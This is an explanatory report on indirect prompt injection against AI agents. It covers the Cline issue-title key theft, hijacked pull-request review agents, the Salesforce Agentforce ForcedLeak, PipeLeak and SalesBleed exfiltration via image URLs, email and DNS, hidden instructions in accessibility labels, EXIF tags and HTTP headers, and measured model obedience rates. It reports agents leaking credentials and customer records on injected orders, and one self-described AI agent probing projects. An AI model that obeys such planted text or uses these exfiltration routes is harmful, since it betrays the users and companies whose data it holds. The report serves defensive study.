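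At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the surviving key to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program on npm. Apart from the version number, the only change from the previous release was an added line that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, without the user asking for it. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later and revoked the right key. It compared releases from the whole period with its source code and found no other unauthorised ones. The editor extensions, which have far more users, were not affected.

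The security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*, a digest of press coverage. Automated systems download packages too, so the number of people affected may be lower. Microsoft noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs told The Hacker News (2026) that the overall impact was low because OpenClaw is not malicious and the package did not start OpenClaw's background service.

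OSV's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026) reproduces the GitHub advisory, which also rates the incident as low severity. That is fair for what this package did, but whoever held the key could have put anything in the release, and it would have run on the computers of programmers, who tend to have keys of their own.

Cline has suspended AI triage and says any future version will have read-only access and no shell. Jobs that hold publishing keys no longer use the cache. Cline also stopped keeping long-lived npm keys, and each release now carries a signed record of the workflow and source code that produced it. When staff replace a key, they have to test that the old one no longer works.

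### Did somebody use a title?

Cline confirms that the triage workflow was vulnerable, that it failed to revoke an exposed key, and that an outsider used the key to publish a package. It says only that an attacker "could" write a title that tricked Claude, not that someone obtained the key this way. The GitHub advisory mentions a compromised key but not issue titles. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the thief obtained the key.

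The rest of the account is a reconstruction. Khan had been watching Cline's public build records and saw odd failures in the nightly jobs between 31 January and 3 February. They resembled the traces left by a cache-tampering tool he had released. He thought the triage agent was the most obvious way in, but could not be sure.

Michael Bargury, another security researcher, used an AI investigation tool to recover a deleted Cline issue from a public archive of GitHub activity (*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, 2026). An unknown account had opened the issue on 28 January with instructions for the agent in its title, then closed it about five minutes later and changed the title to "user error". The wording of the instructions closely followed tests that Khan had run in his copy of the repository, which was public at the time.

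Khan's post of 9 February cannot be blamed for giving an attacker the idea, because the issue was opened twelve days earlier. By then his private report had been pending for almost four weeks. His public test repository may have revealed the method instead, although he was otherwise trying to keep it private.

Bargury concludes with high confidence that this account stole the key and published the package, probably as a demonstration. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) also states as fact that an unknown actor exploited the flaw. The attempt is well documented, and the order of events fits. The issue came first, the build failures followed three days later, and the anonymous email came a week after the failures. But neither Bargury nor Cline has published a record of the agent following the title's instructions, or anything that directly ties the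 account to the release. An attack through the title probably succeeded, but the public evidence does not prove it.

### Pull request titles

A pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code, also has a title. Many projects use AI agents to review pull requests. In April 2026 the researcher Aonan Guan described three attacks on such agents in a post that ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces in full.

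One of them used only the title. Claude Code Security Review, a tool from Anthropic that checks proposed changes for security flaws, copied the title of each change into its prompt unaltered. Its agent ran with no restrictions on its tools and had access to every key the job held. In a test repository, Guan's title made the agent run commands and include the keys in its review, which the tool then posted publicly as a security finding. The keys also appeared in the job's log, where few people would look.

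Anthropic rated the flaw as critical, at 9.4 out of 10, and paid Guan $100. It told him that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", added a warning to the documentation and blocked the command he had used. Guan objects that other commands reveal the same keys, so a list of forbidden commands will always have gaps. He recommends a list of permitted commands instead, which seems right, especially for an agent that reads and comments on code.

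Guan and two researchers from Johns Hopkins University also used an issue title followed by several comments to make Google's Gemini CLI Action post its key in public. His third attack, on GitHub's Copilot agent, used the body of an issue. Google and GitHub paid him too, but according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*, none of the companies published an advisory or requested a catalogue number. Projects still running old versions of these tools would therefore have had no official notice of the problem.

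Many projects that use these reviewers are not exposed to attacks from strangers. By default, GitHub withholds a project's keys from jobs started by an outsider's pull request, though Guan notes that some projects turn this protection off. In *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) searched 13,392 AI workflows with an automated tool and confirmed 496 as exploitable.

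One flaw can also affect many projects at once when they share a component. In January 2026, a researcher known as RyotaK told Anthropic about a flaw in its Claude Code action itself, the component that Cline's triage job had used. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* explains that Anthropic ran the vulnerable workflow in the action's own repository, so an attacker could have altered the component that thousands of other projects download. Anthropic fixed the main flaw within four days. In June, Microsoft (2026) reported another way the action could expose secrets when it processed text from outsiders.

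### A file name for a shell, and an issue for a model

In late February 2026 a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw, which described itself as an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, began probing the automated jobs of public projects. It opened 16 pull requests and two issues in four days. Datadog received some of them. *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, describes two attacks that are useful to compare.

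On 27 February the account proposed a change to one of Datadog's security scanners. The change included a file whose name was a shell command. A Datadog job pasted the names of changed files into a script, and the shell ran the command. The first attempt failed, but a second worked 18 minutes later, and the account used it to add a harmless change on a separate branch. Datadog's company-wide rules kept the account away from the main code, and the job held no critical secrets. Datadog repaired the script the same day.

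About two hours after its first attempt, the account opened two issues in another Datadog repository, where Claude assigns new issues to teams. Their titles looked ordinary, but the text below contained instructions for Claude to label every open issue and change the file that lists who is responsible for the code. Claude declined both times and noted in its output that someone had attempted a prompt injection.

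The older attack, on the script, succeeded and the attack on the language model failed, but this does not show that the model is safer. Passing the file name as a variable fixes the script completely, much as a parameterised query protects a database. Daelman points out that Google's Gemini CLI workflow already passed issue titles as variables, which protected the shell but not the model.

Claude's refusals depended on recognising two rather blatant messages. Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts has a 21.7 percent chance of succeeding at least once against Claude Opus 4.6. The figure is 40.7 percent for the older Sonnet 4.5, and 58.4 percent after only ten attempts for the small Haiku 4.5. An attacker can open another issue with almost no effort, so these figures are more useful here than the result of a single try.

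Datadog advises keeping a title out of the prompt and saving it in a file for the model to read. Daelman gives a reason to think this may not achieve much. In Aikido's tests of Claude Code workflows that any user could start, an attacker could almost always obtain a privileged key, even when the agent had fetched the outside text itself. Datadog's other measures look stronger. Its example agent can read only one file and write only one file, and a script accepts the answer only if it is one of three fixed categories. A hostile title could then do little more than cause a wrong label.

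### Attempts across GitHub

In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) tested whether such refusals are typical. They ran real AI workflows in temporary GitHub repositories, so the outcome depended on GitHub's actual permissions as well as the model. Six of nine models resisted every attack made through the body of a pull request or issue. One attack in four succeeded against each of two smaller Gemini models from Google, and both attacks tried on the old GPT-4o mini succeeded. The researchers ran each attack only five times, and they calculate that five failures in five runs are compatible with a success rate as high as 43 percent.

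Attacks through configuration files were much more successful. Coding agents look for files with particular names, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, and load them as instructions from the project's owner. In these workflows, the agent loaded them even when they came from a stranger's unaccepted pull request. Both attacks of this kind worked on seven of the nine models, and only Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted them. The file name determines how much authority the agent gives the text inside, even though the name itself contains no instruction.

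In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments for text that GitHub does not display but passes to agents. They found 43 attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items. Most of the text addressed to AI systems was harmless, and two thirds of it came from projects giving instructions to their own agents.

The few attackers often chose their targets carefully. Seventeen of the 43 attacks addressed a project's triage agent, and nine named the agent's real tools or output fields, which the attacker could have learned only by reading the workflow. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the attacks against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19 percent of them. Cheap, fast models are a natural choice for sorting thousands of issues, so this result may matter more than it would for a model few projects use.

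The search covered only hidden text, so its count excludes instructions in visible titles, like the one in the Cline issue. Nobody appears to have measured how common those are.

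## What is known about form entries, page labels and image metadata?

Sales departments put forms on their websites for strangers to fill in. Between September 2025 and September 2026, three security companies showed that an entry in such a form could make Salesforce's AI agents send customer records to an outsider. Text can also reach a model through the labels on a web page or the tags stored in an image file, although there is very little evidence on image tags.

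### ForcedLeak

Salesforce's main product is a customer relationship management (CRM) database, where a company keeps its contacts, deals and notes on possible buyers. The Web-to-Lead feature gives the company a public form for website visitors or people at a trade fair to fill in, and saves each entry as a "lead", a record of a possible buyer. Employees can ask Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents, to read the leads and help with replies.

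In July 2025 Noma Security, a start-up that sells protection for AI agents, found that Agentforce would follow instructions in a lead, and named the flaw ForcedLeak. *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed* (Martin, 2025) reports that Noma's researchers first asked the agent general knowledge questions, including what colour red and yellow make. The agent answered, so it evidently accepted requests unrelated to sales.

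*ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025), a forum copy of Noma's own post, gives the length limits for the form's fields: 40 characters for a first name or company, 80 for a last name or email address, and 42,000 for the Description field. Noma rejected the short fields as too limited and chose Description because it had room for multi-step instructions.

Short fields are not safe, though, as the attacks through Windows user names and file names showed.

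Noma also wrote the employee's request, in which an imaginary salesperson asked the agent to check the lead, respond to the person's questions and draft an email with the answers. The request is believable, but answering it meant treating the entry as a set of questions, so the instructions in the entry fitted the task. The test doesn't show what the agent would have done if asked only to count the week's new leads.

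The agent answered the harmless questions in the entry and also followed the harmful instructions. It looked up the email addresses of other leads and put them in the URL of an image in its reply. When software loaded the image to display the reply, the request sent the email addresses to a server that Noma controlled.

### A five-dollar domain

Salesforce's pages come with a Content Security Policy, a list of the domains from which the browser may load images and other material. This policy should have blocked that image, but Noma found an expired domain on the list and bought it for $5. The browser then treated Noma's server as a trusted part of Salesforce.

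According to Martin, Noma said the theft "would have been impossible" without this step. The language model followed the instructions, but the data got out because of an administrative lapse unrelated to AI. According to SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*, the trusted domain also gave the attack a good chance of going unnoticed.

The Hacker News (2025) gives ForcedLeak a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports an earlier score of 9.1. Both scores are far above the medium rating given to the flaw in Gemini's log summaries. The published accounts describe Noma's demonstration and do not name any company that lost data.

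### Which link Salesforce cut

Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged it on 31 July. Salesforce regained control of the expired domain and on 8 September began enforcing a list of "Trusted URLs" for its AI agents. Noma published its findings on 25 September.

Under the new rule, an administrator has to approve any outside domain that an agent links to or loads images from, though an approved domain could later expire, as the first one did. PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk* explains that Salesforce replaces any unapproved web address in the agent's answer with a fixed placeholder, so the browser can't request it or the employee click it. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* warns that agents which refer people to outside documentation or feedback forms may stop working properly until an administrator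 adds those sites. It also notes that approving a domain allows it throughout the company's Salesforce system, not only for agents.

ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025) attributes the flaw to poor checking of the AI's input, a model that followed injected instructions too readily, and a bypass of the Content Security Policy. Salesforce's announced repairs addressed the bypass. Its notice, quoted by The Hacker News, describes the list as protection against data escaping "after a successful prompt injection". So the repairs cut the link between the agent's answer and the outside server. Salesforce announced no change to how the agent handles the Description field.

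Salesforce offers a setting that tries to detect injected instructions. PromptArmor says the setting is still in beta and that Salesforce appears to train AI on the data of customers who turn it on, which many companies would not accept for their sales records.

Filtering web addresses in the agent's output to stop data leaks was a sensible first fix. It works however an attacker words the instructions, and it follows David C's advice to limit what a confused model can do. But PromptArmor points out that the filter covers only those addresses, and an agent may have other ways to send data. An agent that can use tools needs other protection, such as a person who approves its actions.

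### Email, then DNS

In April 2026 Capsule Security described an attack that CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) calls PipeLeak. The instructions again arrived through a public lead form, but this time the Agentforce agent sent the records out by email, so the attack didn't need a web address in the answer.

Salesforce at first called the problem "configuration-specific", meaning it depended on how a customer had set up the agent. Claw Times, a news aggregator, reports that Salesforce later fixed "the specific scenario described" and made human confirmation the default for actions involving email. If so, customers who had not changed the setting were presumably running agents that could previously send email without human confirmation.

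Capsule found a similar flaw in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, and named it ShareLeak. The flaw, which had a severity score of 7.5, let instructions in through a form in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing documents within a company. According to Claw Times, Capsule reported it on 24 November 2025 and Microsoft patched it on 15 January 2026. A week later, Microsoft listed it in the public catalogue of software flaws as *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026). OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) records that both companies issued patches.

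On 24 September 2026, a year after Noma's disclosure, Zenity Labs published an attack through the same Web-to-Lead form and named it SalesBleed. Poireault (2026) reports in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* that an instruction in a lead made the agent retrieve company names and deal sizes. The data left through DNS, the system computers use to find a domain's network address. A DNS lookup sends the domain name to other servers, so it can carry a little information out. This got past the filter Salesforce had introduced after ForcedLeak. Zenity reported the problem in June, and Salesforce finished repairing the filter on 18 August.

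The Japanese news report *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026) adds that an attacker could make Agentforce post phishing messages in Slack, a workplace chat service. Employees are probably less suspicious of a link from their company's assistant than of one in a stranger's email.

Zenity described SalesBleed as a "zero-click" attack, which is slightly misleading. The victim doesn't have to click a link, but the instruction had no effect until an employee asked the AI to process the record (Antipov, 2026, *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*). Only companies that gave their leads to an agent were at risk. Their employees could trigger the attack during ordinary work, with no odd link or attachment to warn them.

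Salesforce may have made unannounced improvements to how the agent handles form entries, but SalesBleed showed that in 2026 an outsider's text in a lead could still direct the agent. The fix was again to the outbound filter.

Zenity's researchers say the same danger exists in any agent that reads records submitted by outsiders, displays links or images, and can reach sensitive data. Salesforce's repairs have focused on links, images and email, but limiting the agent's access to data may be easier. To answer an enquiry, an agent needs only that lead's record and perhaps a price list. An attacker using Zenity's method could have requested anything within reach of the agent's search tool, which typically includes the company's accounts and contacts.

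### How a browser agent reads labels

A browser agent visits websites on a user's behalf, for example to book a ticket, so the outsider here is the website. The agent can work from a screenshot, the page's HTML, or the accessibility tree. Browsers build this tree for screen readers, the programs that read pages aloud to blind people. It gives a role and a name for each button, text box, picture or other element, and where needed a state, such as whether a box is ticked. Agent designers like it because it is much shorter than the HTML and lists what a user can operate.

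The name in the tree can differ from the text on the screen. Suppose that the small railway's website has a search button and a photograph:

```
<button aria-label="Search for trains">Go</button>
<img src="engine.jpg" alt="Green engine at the platform">
```

A sighted visitor sees a button marked "Go" and a picture of an engine. In the accessibility tree, the same two items look roughly like this:

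```
button "Search for trains"
image "Green engine at the platform"
```

The tree omits the word "Go" because the `aria-label` attribute, a name written for screen readers, takes priority over the visible text. The picture's name comes from its alternative text, a description for people who can't see it. An agent that receives the tree reads two phrases that the person watching the screen does not see. If either contained an instruction, the user could not easily tell why the agent had acted strangely.

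The website's owner writes most of these labels, and an owner who wants to deceive visitors can also do so in visible text. But social networks and some shops let people write alternative text for the pictures they upload, so a stranger can put text in the accessibility tree of an honest owner's site.

An agent can't ignore labels, because many buttons show only an icon, such as a magnifying glass, and the label is the only text that explains what the button does. Removing labels from the page would also make it unusable for the people who rely on them.

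The format in which models receive a page seems to affect how often they follow instructions in it. The researchers who searched the web for instructions aimed at AI systems also ran 5,200 controlled experiments, with 13 models and four ways of representing a page. Smaller models followed the instructions in up to 8 percent of cases when they received the page as plain text, and less often when the representation kept the page's structure.

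A likely reason is that structure gives a model some evidence of what each piece of text is for. A command looks more out of place as the name of a picture than in the middle of a paragraph. The accessibility tree keeps some of that evidence because it gives every item a role. But the 8 percent figure covers instructions in web pages generally, so it can't serve as an estimate for labels or alternative text.

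### Six instructions on a page about bins

For many assistants, a program called a text extractor first reduces the page to plain text, so the model receives neither the HTML nor the accessibility tree. It can read only the fields that the extractor keeps.

*Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a test that Adrian Saxton, who runs a system of several AI agents at home, carried out on 15 September 2026. He published an imitation of a council's page about bin collections containing six instructions for AI assistants, most of them invisible to a human reader. They included instructions to run a command, email his configuration files to an outside address, and tell him that a £52 subscription was free.

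Two of the six instructions never reached a model. One was in an HTML comment, a note in the code that browsers don't display, and the other was in the alternative text of an image. The kind of extractor Saxton used collects only the parts of HTML that count as text, which excludes comments and attributes such as alternative text. It also ignores the styling rules that tell a browser what to hide, so the other four instructions looked the same as the collection days in the extracted text.

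The extractor dropped the alternative text because of how it defines text, not to filter for safety, and a different tool could easily keep it. Many programs that convert pages to Markdown, a simple text format popular with AI developers, preserve image descriptions because the format has a place for them. The accessibility tree would also have kept the alternative text, but it leaves out elements that a page marks as hidden from screen readers, and Saxton's extractor kept one of those. A developer who changes how an agent reads pages, perhaps to save money, may therefore unintentionally change which fields an outsider can use.

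Saxton asked about the bins from his phone, in a run set up like his scheduled jobs, and through a research agent that could run commands and send email. Each time, he got the correct prices and days and a warning that listed the four instructions as untrusted. He then checked for new files, tasks, emails and agents, and found none.

This was a good result from a small test. Three refusals in three runs are statistically compatible with an attacker succeeding more than half the time, even if one treats the three set-ups as the same. Several of the instructions were also blatant, such as the one to email configuration files to a stranger when the user had asked about bins. Saxton calls a refusal that the model chooses "a behaviour, not a control", and doesn't rely on the refusals himself.

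Saxton's control is a small program that runs before every tool call. After an agent reads a web page, the program blocks all calls that write, send or execute anything for the rest of that run. This resembles the rule David C likes, under which a model's privileges drop when it reads an outsider's text. The control works for Saxton's agents because he keeps page reading separate from other work. It would not work for an agent that has to read a page and then fill in a form on it.

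### EXIF tags and pixels

A photograph's alternative text is part of the web page, but the image file can also contain text. The EXIF standard has fields for the date, exposure and location of the picture, and for free text such as a description, the photographer's name and a copyright notice. Other standards add captions and keywords. Anyone who has the file can change these fields with common software.

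A model that can interpret images normally doesn't receive their metadata tags. Software first decodes the file into a grid of pixels, which doesn't include the tags. It then often resizes the grid, and divides it into small patches that it turns into numbers for the model. If somebody uploads a holiday photograph whose description tag contains an instruction and asks what the picture shows, the instruction ordinarily won't reach the model.

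An EXIF tag matters when other software extracts it as text and puts it in the prompt. A photo library might do this so that its assistant can search by date and description. A publishing system might copy a stored caption onto a web page, where it becomes ordinary text. A coding agent might run a command that lists a file's details and get the tags back as tool output. In these cases, a model that handles only text would be as exposed as one that can interpret images.

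There is almost no evidence that anyone has attacked an assistant through image metadata. None of the incidents or experiments described above used an EXIF tag, and there is no success rate to report. The reason to take this route seriously is that models have followed instructions from file names, logs and form entries, and text from a tag would look much the same once it was in the prompt. There is no information on how many products include that text in their prompts.

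Many websites delete metadata tags from uploaded photographs to protect privacy, because a tag can reveal where somebody lives. This also removes any instructions in the tags. But photo libraries keep the tags for sorting and searching, and are also among the products with the most reason to give them to a model.

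## How common are instructions for AI systems in the metadata of web pages?

Instructions aimed at AI systems are rare on the public web, and few known examples are meant to make a model steal or destroy anything. In the most detailed search so far, published in April 2026, Khodayari and colleagues found 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages. About half were in response headers, short fields that a web server sends ahead of each page. That share depends heavily on a few templates and on where the researchers looked, so it may overstate the importance of headers as a route to a model. The site's owner also writes these headers, whereas a visitor wrote the ones that carried the attacks on Gemini and Cloudflare.

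### A search of 1.2 billion addresses

Khodayari and colleagues took most of their data from Common Crawl, a public archive that copies billions of web pages at a time. They searched 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts, about half of the archive's October 2025 edition. (A host is the part of a web address that identifies the server, such as www.example.org.) They added 3,346 records from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for servers, including ones that no other site links to.

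Running an AI classifier on so many pages would have cost too much, so the researchers searched for fixed phrases. They collected phrases from research papers, blog posts and public demonstrations, then added variants by swapping in synonyms, for a total of 3,963. Typical phrases were commands for a model to disregard its earlier instructions or take on a new role.

The search produced 31,206 matches. Many came from tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, which contain the same phrases without addressing a model. The researchers grouped similar matches, inspected groups and individual pages by hand, and kept only matches that functioned as instructions to an automated system. About half of the matches met this criterion.

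Khodayari and colleagues found the surviving instructions on 285 hosts in the Common Crawl data, or one in about 87,000, and on about one page in 124,000. The real numbers must be higher, because a phrase search misses any wording that is not on its list. Abbi Labs' *531 websites served AI coding agents a "backup" file* (2026) describes a case from December 2026 in which 531 domains, nearly all at one hosting provider, had an identical file with instructions for coding agents to copy a project's entire history to an outside server. This one file was on more domains than all the instructions found in Common Crawl. It read like documentation for an ordinary backup tool, so a search for well-known attack phrases could easily have missed it. Nobody knows whether any agent followed the instructions.

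### Where the instructions were

When the small railway's server answers a request, it sends a few response headers before the page:

```
HTTP/1.1 200 OK
Content-Type: text/html
X-Engine-Colour: green
```

The browser uses `Content-Type` to decide how to treat the content that follows. Browsers ignore `X-Engine-Colour`, which the owner invented. Owners can add such headers freely. Most of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found were in headers or other places that a browser does not display.

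| Location | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Response headers | 7,887 | 1,648 |
| Structured data | 1,996 | 76 |
| Comments in the page's code | 675 | 48 |
| Page metadata (titles and descriptive tags) | 221 | 68 |
| Ordinary page elements, such as paragraphs | 4,608 | 330 |

Structured data is a block of code that describes a page to search engines, for example by giving a product's name and price. The descriptive tags include the text that a social network displays when somebody shares a link, so an instruction there can be copied to another site and reach an AI system that never visited the original page. The researchers also found an instruction in an image's alternative text, one of the fields that Saxton's text extractor dropped.

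In January 2026, the researchers opened the pages that had instructions in ordinary elements, and only 5 percent of those instructions were visible. The pages' styling hid 59 percent, and most of the rest were no longer there.

The claim that 70 percent of instructions are in undisplayed parts of a page depends largely on the header count. Without headers, the share falls to 39 percent.

### How solid is the header figure?

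The researchers counted every header match as genuine without reviewing it, because they thought the matched phrases were very unlikely to occur in a standard header. They applied a stricter standard elsewhere and rejected about two thirds of the matches. They call the header rule conservative, although it can only raise the count.

The rule probably produced few accidental matches. All 7,887 matches were in headers with names such as X-AI, X-LLM and X-ChatGPT, which site owners evidently created for AI systems or bots. If accidental matches were common, some would have appeared in ordinary headers too.

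A bigger problem is that half of the hosts in the study, 1,018, had the same template, with instructions for a model to repeat a fixed text endlessly. The X-LLM header was on 1,017 hosts. These are very likely the same servers, and they may run the same software or belong to one operator.

Common Crawl contributed only 285 hosts, so more than 1,300 of the hosts with header instructions must have come from Censys and Shodan. The researchers asked those services only for records that matched a phrase, so there is no way to calculate what share of servers matched. trackr.live's *Half the Validated Prompt Injections Rode in HTTP Headers* (2026), a commentary on the study, therefore treats the 51 percent as a description of what the researchers collected, not of the web, and calls much of the header text dull.

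Counting instructions also makes them look more widespread than they are. Of the 363 templates, 54 account for 95 percent of the instructions. Four of the ten templates found on the most pages each occur on a single host, and one host had 2,180 instructions. The number of hosts is a better guide to how many people put these instructions on their pages, though it can be too high if one person runs many servers.

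### A second scan of headers

In October 2026 the security company Signals Corps published a scan of response headers alone. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) reports that the scan covered 217 million responses, a tenth of Common Crawl's September 2026 edition. Andrews looked for any header written for an AI system, not only for attack phrases.

Andrews found such headers on 7,959 sites, but only 30 sent what she classed as injection attempts, and 22 of those were pranks. Most of the other sites (7,271) sent a pointer, a header that gives the address of something an agent might find useful. Pointers usually led to an llms.txt file, in which a site describes itself for language models. A pointer can be helpful, but an agent that follows it fetches more text from an unknown source, and Andrews advises treating the destination as untrusted. When Signals Corps read the llms.txt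 responses of 113,457 sites, it found injection attempts in two.

Andrews counted 30 sites, whereas Khodayari and colleagues counted 7,887 individual instructions, often hundreds on one host. Her sample was also less than a fifth of the size of theirs, and she did not use Censys or Shodan. The fairest comparison is between her 30 sites and the 285 hosts that they found in Common Crawl, although their count covers instructions in page text as well as headers. Those results are reasonably close given the difference in sample size.

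X-AI was the most common header for injection attempts in both scans. Andrews found it on 24 of her 30 sites, so at most six used only something else, such as the X-LLM header that was common in the earlier study. The thousand servers with the X-LLM header were probably never in Common Crawl, although their operator could have removed it in the eleven months between the two crawls.

Her AI keywords also matched headers on a further 1,709 sites that were not addressing AI, so automatic matching in headers can go wrong. Her keywords were presumably broader than a list of attack phrases, so the error rate may differ for Khodayari and colleagues. She also found that 139 sites sent a header recording whether they had classified the visitor as an AI bot, and 136 of them had. A site that can recognise bots could send them text that nobody else receives. It could also send one thing to Common Crawl's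 crawler and another to a user's assistant, and a scan of the archive would not detect the difference.

Instructions in response headers can affect a model only if its software passes the headers on, and many tools for fetching pages keep only the page. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, listed ten delivery methods in its study of injections on live web pages, and Andrews notes that none of them used response headers. Instructions in headers are easy to find in an archive that records everything a server sent, but this doesn't mean that assistants often read them.

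### Who writes a header?

Request headers, such as User-Agent, go from the browser or agent to the server, in the opposite direction to response headers. The two look alike, but an instruction in a request header threatens different people than one in a response header.

A site's owner, or a company that runs the server for them, writes the response headers. An instruction in them is meant for the visitor's assistant. The owner has to wait for an assistant to visit and usually can't know what permissions it will have. Anyone can request the page and see the instruction, and the domain gives some indication of who is responsible.

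Visitors to a website write the request headers, and an instruction placed there threatens the company that runs the site, as in Tenable's test on Gemini. The visitor chooses the target and doesn't need a website. The text goes into logs that outsiders can't inspect.

The visitor can also give a false identity. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Are Posing as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek to Target Credentials* describes automated scanners that used the names of AI companies' crawlers in their User-Agent headers while looking for files that leak passwords. IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), a draft internet standard, proposes that bots sign their requests, so that a site could search its logs for verifiable identities rather than names anyone can type. Signatures would help sites recognise honest bots, but the text in unsigned requests would be no safer, and sites could hardly turn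 away every visitor without a signature.

Researchers can't use a web crawl to count instructions in request headers. Common Crawl records what servers sent to its own crawler, not what other visitors sent to those servers. The 7,887 header instructions and Andrews's 30 sites therefore don't show how often attackers put instructions in browser names. Companies would have to search their own logs to find out.

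### What do the instructions ask for?

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the instructions by aim, and some had more than one. The largest group, 8,894 instructions, was meant to disrupt AI systems. Nearly all of these were requests for useless output, such as random numbers or one word repeated millions of times.

The researchers classify disruption as offensive, but many site owners probably saw it as self-defence. Some texts combine the request for random numbers with a notice about AI training, and the most common targets were programs that collect data from websites. An owner who doesn't want their writing in a training set may hope that nonsense will keep it out.

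Openly protective instructions were also common. The researchers counted 4,093 that tried to protect data, about half concerning personal information and half copyright. Another 3,096 were meant to detect bots. Most of these told an AI to include a particular word or phrase in its answer, so that an employer, for example, could recognise an automated job application. A smaller number were traps that told an agent to contact an outside address and so reveal itself.

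These owners have few better options, because AI agents do not consistently respect robots.txt, the file that site owners have long used to tell crawlers which pages to avoid. Khodayari and colleagues argue for a standard way to state such preferences that software can read and owners can enforce. If such a standard worked, many of the instructions in their collection would be unnecessary, and the malicious ones would be easier to pick out.

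Instructions that served the author at a reader's expense were less common. The researchers found 1,521 that tried to manipulate reputations, for instance by asking for a positive review. Of all the instructions they found, 48 promoted a job candidate. Another 157 contained commands, such as to delete files or database tables. Only 13, on ten hosts, asked for secrets or for a model's system prompt, but these mostly suited customer-support agents, which may have access to customers' data.

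Site operators wrote about 80 percent of the instructions in this collection. Most of the rest were in material that platforms publish for others, such as job advertisements. Comments and similar user posts contributed 1.4 percent. Instructions were less common on popular sites and most common on sites ranked between 100,000th and one millionth.

The researchers describe the instructions as durable. Of the affected pages that the Internet Archive had also saved a year earlier, 66 percent already contained an instruction. But this figure covers only pages that still had an instruction in October 2025, so it leaves out any that owners had removed by then. Tracking the instructions forwards suggests they are less durable, since about a third of those in ordinary page elements had gone by January 2026, often because a job listing had closed or a form had changed.

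### Is the number of malicious instructions growing?

Google published a scan of Common Crawl in April 2026. It searched page text for popular attack phrases, used Gemini to judge whether each match fitted the surrounding page, and had people check the results. Google found pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, business promotion, and some helpful guidance, such as requests that an AI summary include relevant context. The few attempts to steal data were crude, and the example Google gave was a website author's experiment. Google also found instructions to delete a user's files but thought they were unlikely to work.

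Google repeated the scan on several editions of the archive and found that malicious cases rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, but it gave no absolute numbers. The count could have gone from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300, and in the first case a couple of people running experiments could account for the increase. Google expects attacks to become more frequent and more sophisticated, mainly because AI systems are becoming more valuable targets and attackers can automate their own work. That is plausible, but one rise over three months adds little support. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which covered this report and a similar one from the security company Forcepoint, opened by saying that the web was "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for agents.

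Google's percentage isn't directly comparable with the other counts. Google left out response headers, where Khodayari and colleagues found half of the instructions in their study. Google also separated pranks from malicious cases, while their study counts a request for random numbers as disruption whatever the motive. A large change in malicious cases could therefore have almost no effect on the study's total.

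The phrase searches all miss instructions that avoid well-known phrases. Kaspersky's *What is prompt injection?* describes an earlier search that also began with such phrases, using search engines and the company's own collections of scam pages and emails. These searches probably undercount serious attacks more than pranks and protests, because careful attackers have a reason to avoid well-known phrases and pranksters and protesters don't.

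### How often do models follow them?

Khodayari and colleagues drew 100 different instructions at random, each with a page it came from. They gave every page to the 13 models in four formats and asked for a summary, for a total of 5,200 trials. The formats were plain text, HTML, a structured snapshot of the displayed page, and the raw server response, which includes the headers. The researchers read all the answers.

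The models followed the instruction in 3.9 percent of trials with plain text, 1.1 percent with HTML or snapshots, and 0.2 percent with raw responses. The three smallest models followed it most often, at 8 percent on plain text, while the other groups averaged between 2.4 and 3.4 percent. The researchers think structured formats help because they contain signs that text was hidden.

The researchers warn against taking the lower rates of obedience for HTML and raw responses as evidence of safety. Both formats are long, and some models could not accept so much text. Errors ended 26 percent of the raw-response trials and 20 percent of the HTML trials, compared with less than 1 percent for plain text, and a failed trial does not show that the model resisted the instructions. Excluding failed trials raises the rates only to about 0.3 percent for raw responses and 1.4 percent for HTML. But the small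 models failed most often and were also the most likely to obey, so a fair comparison might show a smaller gap between these formats and plain text.

Snapshots caused few errors, which makes their low rate more convincing. However, a snapshot may omit the page's hidden text, leaving the model with no instruction to follow.

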